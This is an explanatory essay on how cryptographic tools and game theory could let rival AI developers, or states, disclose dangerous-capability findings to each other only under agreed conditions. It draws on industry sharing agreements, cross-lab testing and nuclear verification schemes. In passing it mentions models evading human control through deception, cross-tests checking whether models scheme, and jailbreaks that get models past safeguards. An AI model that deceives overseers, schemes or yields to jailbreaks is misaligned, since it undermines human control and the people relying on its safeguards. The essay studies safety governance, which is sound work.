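# Using secure computation so rival AI developers can reveal safety information conditionally

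## What AI developers share about dangerous capabilities, and what they hold back

Secure computation is a family of methods, most of them cryptographic, that let parties who do not trust one another compute a result from their private information and learn only that result. One possible use is in AI safety. The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, often before release, and keep much of what they find private. A company might be willing to tell a rival about such a finding if it knew that the rival had found the same thing in its own model or had accepted the same safeguards. But it cannot easily learn this without asking, and asking reveals part of the finding. States that develop AI face the same difficulty. Secure computation could enforce the condition without either side having to disclose its finding first. How much this would add depends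 on what developers already tell each other.

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that an AI model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically against a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry and research, many of whom independently said that current definitions are too vague. This is a problem for regulators, but a bigger one for two companies that want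 to trade findings on condition that both have "the same" capability, because they need a test that gives a yes or a no.

### What a full report contains

Findings about dangerous capabilities come from tests run by the developer's own staff, contracted evaluators, independent researchers or government institutes. A full report has roughly four parts: the score, the test questions, the method used to draw out the capability, and details of the model. A rival could benefit from each part in a different way.

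Even the score, which looks like the most harmless thing to share, shows competitors how far along a developer is. Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies may guard even the expected capability level of a model they have not yet trained, since it gives competitors insight into performance and costs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare for a dangerous capability only while hostile actors either do not know that it exists or cannot get access to a model that has it. A score alone is enough to reveal that the capability exists, and a developer who learns that a rival's model can break into well-defended networks also learns that the ability is within reach and worth looking for.

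Test questions are sensitive because they lose their value once they circulate. A model trained on them, even by accident, gets a high score that doesn't reflect its abilities. In biology, the questions and answers may themselves be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts material from biological safety tests into three tiers (public, shared only with trusted expert networks, and private), with the more restricted tier as the default.

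Testers use the word elicitation for drawing out a capability through prompts, repeated attempts, extra training (fine-tuning), and the software and tools that surround the model (scaffolding). A model that fails a task when someone simply asks may succeed with the right tools, so a score means little to a reader who does not know how hard the testers tried. In one scenario in O'Brien and colleagues, academic researchers use scaffolding and fine-tuning to get a biological design tool to produce viable viruses that the plain tool would not have produced so readily. The elicitation method is probably the easiest part of a report to reuse. A rival can try it on its own model right away, and a thief could use it as instructions.

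O'Brien and colleagues would leave some model details out of reports, even those to a government. These are the architecture, datasets, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques, which thieves would target if they wanted to build a competing system. They would include the amount of computing power, down to the number of chips and the location of the data centre. Belfield, however, lists computing power among the facts that companies hesitate to publish, because it hints at cost and performance. Belfield adds that disclosing datasets could reveal sources that competitors don't know about or supply evidence for copyright suits. A report suitable for a government may therefore still reveal too much to a competitor, so A and B would have to agree on what to include before exchanging reports.

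### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers share some information about dangerous capabilities. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks to national security and public safety. The agreement covers three categories: vulnerabilities, meaning flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as weapons development, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The last category matters most here because it includes findings of dangerous capabilities.

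The agreement is voluntary, and only members receive information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, names the six firms in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all for safety and security, including better threat detection, safety evaluations, safeguards and incident response. Such a limit is easier to write for a list of jailbreaks than for an elicitation method. An engineer who has read how a competitor got a hacking score out of a model cannot forget the method when she returns to product work, and nobody outside her company could tell whether she had used it.

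It is hard to judge how much information has passed through the channel. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a non-profit's review of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, has since provided some of those details. It stated that members had successfully shared the covered information, and gave security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop test datasets and guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. But the progress report contains no counts and describes no case in which one firm told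 the others that its unreleased model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Most of the concrete examples are information that a company loses little by sharing. A jailbreak that works on one firm's model often works on another's, for instance, so all the firms benefit from the patch.

In its issue brief, the Forum describes information sharing as heavily dependent on trust and warns that it quickly loses value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with frontier AI companies outside its membership, where trust will presumably be lower.

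### Rivals testing each other's models

A developer can also learn about a rival's model by testing it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) reported that its researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already on sale, through an interface open to any programmer (an API), with some of the safeguards outside the model relaxed. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) suggests greater access, describing the two companies as briefly opening up closely guarded models.

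The tests covered four areas: whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them, how well it resists jailbreaks, how often it makes things up, and whether it schemes. The Claude models followed instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch fabrication, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and were wrong more often. OpenAI said it was looking for propensities, the kinds of bad behaviour a model might attempt, and was not carrying out full threat modelling. The exercise shows that two competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. It has little bearing on dangerous-capability findings, since neither company had to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

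In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, along with their lawyers, discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws or dangers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news flash summarising that report, gives the main terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's data.

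OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's report that they abandoned it "for unknown reasons" and guesses at what those were. A tester learns what guardrails its rival uses and where they fail. It also collects outputs that it could use for distillation, the training of a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. And a written warning from a competitor would help anyone who later sued the company for releasing the model anyway. Ehsan writes for investors and at second hand, so these are not the companies' own reasons, but they are plausible, and the promise not to keep data suggests that the lawyers were concerned about distillation or something like it. The lawyers now have antitrust to consider as well, because by September 2026 four consumers had sued several AI companies over an alleged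 agreement to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Even so, OpenAI said the same month that it was working on safety with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Even a signed deal would have left out unreleased models, which is where an early warning is worth most.

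### A clearinghouse

O'Brien and colleagues proposed reporting dangerous capabilities through a coordinator. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers report software flaws privately so that the people who can fix them find out before the public does. In their proposal, finders discover a dangerous capability and report it to the coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes them to defenders, who act on them. Defenders may be government agencies, AI companies or others, such as firms that synthesise DNA.

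In one of their scenarios, a company discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the test, is alarmed by the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Over the following year, the government and the company use the model to find and patch weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

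O'Brien and colleagues propose that Congress set up the office, preferably with mandatory reporting and sanctions for false or missing reports. They estimate that it would cost about $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling between 100 and 1,000 reports. The proposal covers only American companies and American law. According to the proposal, companies had not been exchanging test results directly because they feared that intellectual property would leak and could not tell whether antitrust law allowed it.

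The clearinghouse would come closest to linking one developer's finding to another's. Once a report arrives, officials could order tests of models of similar scale to see whether the capability is more widespread. But officials would decide this case by case, after the first company had already disclosed its finding. Under the Forum agreement, members decide when to share. In cross-testing, developers get access through a contract or a public API, regardless of the results. None of these arrangements automatically releases a developer's finding to a rival that meets a stated condition, or automatically withholds it from one that doesn't.

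### Two developers and an honest go-between

For example, two developers, A and B, might each run an unreleased model through the same cyberattack test, scored from 0 to 100. A's model scores 72 and B's scores 64, and neither developer knows the other's score. Each will release its report only if the other's model scored at least 60 and the other developer runs the agreed safeguard, such as a monitor that screens users' requests for help with attacks. This agreed statement about the other developer is the condition.

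The example assumes that A and B have already agreed on a test, a threshold and a safeguard. Agreeing on the test alone could take months, since some of the people O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that one company's evaluation often does not transfer easily to another company's model. Even with this agreement, A risks giving away information without learning B's score. If A sends its report, B learns A's score of 72 and everything else in the document, and can still withhold its own score of 64. If A instead asks whether B scored above 60, B can guess why A wants to know.

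A perfectly honest intermediary would solve this problem. Each developer would privately give the intermediary its score, evidence about its safeguard, and its report. The intermediary would check that both scores are at least 60 and that both developers run the safeguard. If A scored 72, B scored 64, and both ran the safeguard, it would give each developer the other's report at the same moment. If B had scored 50 instead, it would tell both developers only that the condition had failed, so neither would learn the other's score. In either case, the intermediary would then forget everything it had received.

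Cryptographers consider a protocol good if the parties learn no more from it than they would have learned from this imaginary intermediary. But if B's model scored 41 and B submits 64, even an honest intermediary will release A's report based on the false score. Input authenticity, the assurance that what a party submits is true, has to come from somewhere else.

Rivals may struggle to find a real intermediary with the four qualities O'Brien and colleagues want in a coordinator: technical expertise, good relations with companies and defenders, impartiality and very strong security. The Forum has the expertise and the relations, but its members are the competitors themselves, and a developer outside the membership has little reason to hand it a secret. Big technology partners are no more neutral. Microsoft, a Forum member, held roughly 27% of OpenAI in September 2026 and had also invested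 in Anthropic, according to Ehsan. A government office can compel and punish, which is useful for regulation but may make developers afraid to confide in it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a tester whose model infers classified nuclear information could even face criminal penalties. It is also hard to think of any office that both an American and a Chinese developer would accept. Whoever held both developers' reports would become an obvious target for spies, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues say the coordinator should take in as little information as it can.

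Several tools could do parts of the intermediary's job without anyone having to play the role:

- A commitment is a short string that fixes a message without showing it, so that its author can open it later but cannot change it.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows a checker that a statement is true, for example that a score is at least 60, and tells the checker nothing else.
- Conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS) is a protocol in which a party can recover a secret only if the parties' inputs satisfy a given condition.
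- Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a protocol by which parties compute a joint result from private inputs and learn only that result.
- A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter.

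## Why a promise to reveal only if the other side does can help

A and B could both gain from exchanging reports and still refuse to start. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why. Suppose each developer either reveals or withholds its report. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each cell.

| | B reveals | B withholds |
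|---|---|---|
| **A reveals** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both reveal, each gains 3 because it understands the danger better and can prepare for it. If A reveals alone, B gets A's elicitation method without giving anything in return, so A loses 2 and B gains 4. A does better by withholding whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B reveals, and 0 instead of −2 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get 0, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

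An ordinary promise doesn't help, because once B's report has arrived, A gets 4 by breaking its word and only 3 by keeping it. But suppose each developer can submit its report irrevocably to a mechanism that releases it only if the other developer submits one too. If B joins, A gets 3. If B refuses, A's report stays sealed and A gets 0, the same as if it had withheld. Joining is worse for A than withholding only if B is about to reveal its report unconditionally, and B has no reason to do that when joining would protect it from the −2. Both developers refusing is still a stable outcome, because joining alone leaves a developer neither better nor worse off.

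If both sides word their promise as "I will reveal if you reveal", each may wait forever for the other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way around this for players who act through computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Neither program has to wait for the other to act, because each only compares the other's source code with its own.

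### Unravelling

The table assumes that each developer knows what the other's report is worth. In practice B doesn't know whether A's model scored 72 or 20, and it may draw conclusions from A's silence.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that a party able to prove what it knows will often end up revealing all of it, without a promise from anyone. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose a government wants to know what share of attack requests a developer's safeguard blocks, and the share is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If no developer disclosed its figure, the government would assume the average, 60%, so a developer at 80% or 100% would gain by proving its figure. Once those developers disclose, the government infers that a silent developer is at 20, 40 or 60%, an average of 40%, so a developer at 60% discloses too. The average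 for a silent developer is then 30%, so a developer at 40% also has a reason to disclose. Only a developer at 20% has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the government can infer its figure from its silence.

Rivals would not need conditional promises if unravelling worked for dangerous-capability findings, but it often fails. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) reviews the known reasons. The audience may not be sure that a silent party has any proof to show, because a developer that never ran the cyberattack test is as silent as one that ran it and disliked the result. Disclosure may also be costly. Hagenbach and colleagues showed that full unravelling is certain if the types of party never form a loop in which each would like to be mistaken for the next. Dangerous capabilities could easily create such a loop, because a developer with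 a high score may want to look harmless to regulators, while one with a low score may want to look advanced to investors.

Unravelling can also hurt the side that discloses. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with an attacker and a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker can't tell which she is, so it makes a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. They then add an AI adviser that knows the defender's type, tries to help her and can prove her type publicly. If she is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and her payoff is 3. But the attacker now takes silence to mean that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing.

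Even information that reaches only the defender can hurt her. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the attacker knows that the adviser will inform her privately and changes its move, which cuts her payoff from 3 to 2. These games prove that such harm is possible but don't measure how common it is. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a similar risk in a broad class of games where the other side would use full information to drive a harder bargain. In some equilibria, being able to disclose leaves a party worse off than having no proof to offer.

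### Two countries and a weak point

A party may also stay silent because the proof would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share. If Country 2 rejects it, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and each side suffers losses from the fighting.

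Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and Country 1 could make a sneak attack on either. Country 1 would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it won't make a sneak attack without knowing the location. Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm the strength of its army, but they would also see the weak point.

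The 2022 version of the paper works out the algebra. Let *P* be the probability that a strong Country 2 wins the war, *p* the probability that a weak one does, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the two countries' costs of fighting. Country 1 can offer *P* − *c*₂, which Country 2 would accept whatever its strength, or *p* − *c*₂, which only a weak Country 2 would accept. The low offer is better for Country 1 if it thinks the chance of facing a strong army is below

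(*P* − *p*) / (*P* − *p* + *c*₁ + *c*₂).

For example, if *P* is 0.7, *p* is 0.3 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, this threshold is two-thirds. If Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that Country 2's army is strong, it offers 0.2. A strong Country 2 refuses and fights, because it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from the war. Country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The war destroys 0.2 of value in total.

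If Country 2 lets the inspectors in, Country 1 will raise its offer to 0.6, which is no more than Country 2 expected from fighting. Country 1 will also attack the weak point. If that attack takes away 0.2, Country 2 is left with 0.4. A strong Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, so Country 1 can no longer infer weakness from a refusal.

Conditional disclosure prevents the war. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has already bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong Country 2 and not to exploit the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.7 and Country 1 gets 0.3, so each gets 0.1 more than it expected from war. Both would do better than war with any share for Country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8, but they would still have to agree on one.

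A's report resembles Country 2's inspection. A might want B to know the score of 72, but may find it hard to convince B of it without revealing the elicitation method, which corresponds to the weak point in Country 2's case.

A zero-knowledge proof could sometimes replace the conditional promise, because it would let Country 2 prove its strength and hide everything else. A strong Country 2 would then show its strength, and Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness.

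But proving selected facts is not always enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton borrow an example in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose, much as rivals in a research race both bear their costs. Each firm privately values the prize at *s*, between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, even though it could, and each bids *s*²/2. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner nets 0.48 and the other firm loses 0.18. With binding conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other a token amount, leaving the loser with 0 and the winner with almost 0.8.

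### Commitment games with conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton turn the idea into a general theorem. They start with any game in which each player has private information, which they call its type. Before playing, each player submits a device that can read the other players' devices. The device contains two functions:

- The disclosure function gives a 1 or a 0 for each other player. A 1 means that this player learns the type, and a 0 means that it learns nothing new.
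- The response function gives the action that its owner will take in the game. It depends on the other devices and on a shared random signal, which lets players coordinate on something like a coin toss.

The players agree in advance on a device for each of them and on a target, the actions they will take once they know each other's types. If the other player has submitted the agreed device, the disclosure function gives 1 and the response function gives the target action. Otherwise, the disclosure function gives 0 and the response function gives a punishment. As in Tennenholtz's solution, each device checks which device the other player submitted, so no device has to wait for another's output.

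In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain when they can punish one another. In this one, the players can reach in equilibrium exactly the payoffs that are feasible and interim individually rational.

A set of payoffs is feasible if some joint plan of action, which may depend on everyone's types and on the random signal, would produce it on average. It is interim individually rational if no player gets less than the others could hold it to by punishing it. In symbols, player *j* with type *t*ⱼ must get a payoff *x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) of at least

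max over *a*ⱼ of E[ *u*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ⱼ, *τ*) ],

where *τ* is the others' punishment, *a*ⱼ is any action *j* might take in reply, *u*ⱼ is the resulting payoff, and the average E runs over the types that the other players might have. The same punishment has to work against every type that *j* might be. "Interim" means that *j* knows its own type but not the others'. In the reveal-or-withhold table, the worst that B can do to A is withhold, and A can then secure 0 by withholding too. The payoffs 3, 3 are above this floor for both developers, while −2, 4 falls below it for one of them.

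Suppose first that the target payoffs meet both conditions. If everyone submits the agreed devices, all players disclose their types and play the target. If player *j* submits something else, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate the punishment, but they disclose nothing to *j*. By the definition of the floor, *j* then expects no more than the target would have given it, so it has no reason to deviate. Conversely, suppose the payoffs come from an equilibrium. They are feasible because they arise from actual play. No player gets less than its floor, because it could then do better by submitting a different device.

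The proof requires that *j* not know the other players' types. The floor is based on that assumption, and a player who knew the types might escape the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare their devices with some that Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012, which disclose information unconditionally. Unconditional disclosure leaves the punishing player open to exploitation, so those earlier devices can sustain fewer outcomes.

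Verification also makes more outcomes possible. In 2013 Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can bind their actions but can't prove their types. In her theorem, outcomes must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by lying about its type. The deal between the two countries isn't incentive compatible, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7 instead of 0.3. If inspectors can check Country 2's strength, it can't lie about it, and the deal becomes possible.

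Requiring devices to match exactly is brittle, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a comma would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore use a program that responds to the other program's behavior, extending a 2019 design by Oesterheld. In the simplest version, the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does against it. The small probability guarantees that this mutual simulation ends. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, "cooperating" includes disclosing one's type, and the shared random signal makes all copies stop simulating together. A player who cheats can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

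The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes input authenticity, since players can withhold their types but can't misstate them. It also assumes that the devices are binding and that the players have already settled on a target. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and commitment power this requires. They add that a player who shows its source code may give away the secret inside it. One remedy they suggest is a secure box where copies of AI agents inspect each other's code. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that a device refused to disclose. They think secure multiparty computation might do a similar job.

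The theorem also accounts only for the players' payoffs. A and B could punish each other by withholding a warning that hospitals or power companies need, which is one reason a legal duty to warn might override their deal.

### Races that information makes riskier

In some models of technology races, rivals are safer knowing less about each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. A parameter called enmity sets how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

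For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks only if that capability is low, and a low-capability team wins only if its rival's capability is also low. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be near the bottom, so public information is more dangerous in the top row. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private.

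In this model the team that is ahead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). How much a lead improves the chance of winning depends on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the leader becomes certain to win. They find that rivals compete less when public information shows they are far apart, but cut corners when it shows they are close. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public information is riskier than private only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.5 on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44 gives a 95% chance of winning.

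Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical cases. The United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. But secrecy had worse results with long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they don't test it. But the missile race does show the danger of claims that nobody can check, since a demand for proof would have exposed Khrushchev's boast.

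There is also some behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind, even if they were not generally inclined to take risks. This finding comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, B might take more risks after learning that A is eight points ahead.

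### When each side is right

In the race models, each team can still choose its level of safety after learning about the others, whereas in the games behind DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, the devices fix the players' actions as well as their disclosures. The race models' warning about information therefore applies to A and B if their agreement covers only the exchange of reports. Their condition could even make matters worse, because it releases reports only when both models have scored at least 60, which excludes many of the lopsided pairs that disclosure would calm. A and B would learn that their scores are 72 and 64, close enough for either to think that cutting corners could decide the race.

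If both developers must run the agreed safeguard, and something enforces that requirement after the exchange, neither can gain an advantage by dropping the safeguard. A developer could still save time on a precaution that the agreement doesn't mention, so the safeguard has to cover a large share of the risk.

Secrecy is also less attractive when rivals want to hold each other to a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can race at full speed or move at the slower speed of safety research, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other deploys its model. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the delay is a year, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain the slower pace, no matter how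 short the delay is. At intermediate risk they can sustain it only if the delay is below a certain limit, and at high risk they can sustain it with any delay. In the intermediate case, firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator with access to their research.

A little more transparency can still do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm wants to stop developing if its rival does, but it learns that the rival has stopped only after a random delay and isn't sure the rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the delays are very long, both may race forever. When each firm is moderately confident that its rival would stop, shortening the delays can at first make things worse, because each prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only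 when detection becomes fast enough. A binding conditional promise avoids this wait because neither firm has to move first.

A developer that is well ahead may need a different bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models competition between states and describes a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides prefer it to a race.

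A and B can also choose how much to exchange. If they learn only that both models scored at least 60 and that both run the safeguard, B can't tell whether A's model scored 61 or 95. Each learns that the other faces the same danger, but not how close the race is.

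## Committing to a finding before revealing it

If developer A names its score first, developer B can adjust its own in response. A commitment prevents this. Each developer sends the other a short string that fixes its report without showing it, and neither reveals its report until both strings have arrived.

A developer can make such a string with a hash function, a public algorithm that turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, the hash. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Computing a hash is easy, while working back from the hash to the message is infeasible. A would proceed as follows:

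1. A writes its message, *m*, for example "Developer A's model scored 72 on the agreed test".
2. A picks a long random number, *r*, such as a string of 256 binary digits, and keeps it secret.
3. A writes *r* and *m* one after the other, computes the hash of the whole, *C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), and sends *C* to B.
4. To open the commitment later, A sends *m* and *r*. B computes the hash itself and checks that it equals *C*.

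*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a study of cryptographic certificates for AI models, defines the two properties a commitment needs. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that *C* leaks nothing about the message, and binding, meaning that A cannot feasibly open the same *C* to a different message.

The random number *r* keeps the score hidden. The score can take only 101 values, so without *r*, B could hash the sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which hash matches. Even a nine-digit number could be found this way. The US Federal Trade Commission pointed out in a technology blog post that a laptop can hash all one billion possible Social Security numbers in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. If *r* has 256 binary digits, B would have to guess which of its 2²⁵⁶ possible values was used, as well as the score.

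To break binding, A would need two messages with the same hash, known as a collision, such as one report with a score of 72 and another with a score of 30. Finding one by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash. However, hash functions can weaken as attacks improve. Researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under the older SHA-1 standard, many years after cryptographers had begun to expect it.

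The message should also name its author. Otherwise B could send A's hash back as its own commitment, wait for A to reveal the message and random number, and then repeat them.

### Opening one line at a time

If A commits to the report with a single hash, it must later reveal the whole report to prove what any part of it said. Using a Merkle tree instead lets A reveal one part and keep the rest secret.

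Suppose A's report has four lines: the score, the safeguard, the test questions and the elicitation method. A hashes each line with its own random number to get four hashes, *h*₁ to *h*₄, which are the leaves of the tree. A then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄. Finally, A hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get the root, and sends only the root to B.

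To open the score, A sends B the score, its random number, *h*₂ and *h*₃₄. B computes *h*₁ from the score and the random number, then *h*₁₂, then the root, and compares the result with the root it holds. If they match, the score was in the original report. B learns nothing about the other three lines, because it has seen only hashes of them. Doubling the number of lines adds one hash to each opening, so a report with a million lines would need about 20 hashes.

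### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

The most detailed plan for using such a tree between adversaries comes from arms control. The United States has asked North Korea for a full declaration of its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities, but handing it over early would give the United States a list of targets to use if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the complete declaration at the start and open it site by site as the talks progress. Glaser and Philippe had earlier explored the idea for warhead stockpiles in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

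A grid covers the map from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with points one minute of arc apart (roughly a mile). That makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point's two coordinates, written in binary and joined, form an 18-digit key. The point at (420, 360), for example, has the key 110100100 101101000. Each digit of the key determines which branch to take on the path through the tree from the root to that point's leaf.

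North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so more than 99.8% of the points are empty. Every empty point still gets a leaf, which commits North Korea to the statement that nothing is there. Since sealed leaves look alike, the United States can't count the sites. North Korea can also open one leaf to prove what it declared about one place. If the tree held only a list of sites, North Korea would have to open the whole list to prove that a particular place was not on it.

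The outer message for each site gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and North Korea could keep it sealed until just before an inspection. The outer message also contains two random numbers. North Korea generates one to hide the contents. The inspectors supply the other, so North Korea cannot compute the outer message's hash until it receives that number. This shows that North Korea made the declaration between receiving the number and handing over the root.

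Inspectors then visit the opened sites to check that the declaration is correct. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with those already known.

Completeness is harder to check, since North Korea could leave a site out. If the United States suspects activity somewhere, it names the coordinates, and North Korea reveals enough of its declaration to show whether it listed a site there. If it did, the inspection can wait; otherwise, inspectors go there at once to check for forbidden activity. A single satellite image could therefore expose an omitted site. The plan assumes that North Korea has agreed not to move weapons between sites.

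### The warhead passport

Warheads move for maintenance, storage and deployment. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) designed a system for the United States and Russia to track each one. A warhead's "passport" is a series of entries recording where it is, its status, what its keepers have done to it and who was responsible. Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner puts the fields of the new entry into a small Merkle tree and sends the other country the root. Each entry also contains the previous entry's root, so neither country can rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch with the root stored in the next one.

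The root comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that the location is on the agreed list and that a journey took a permitted time. In one scenario, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, making the journey longer than the treaty allows. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the entry as an exception and opens the field that explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

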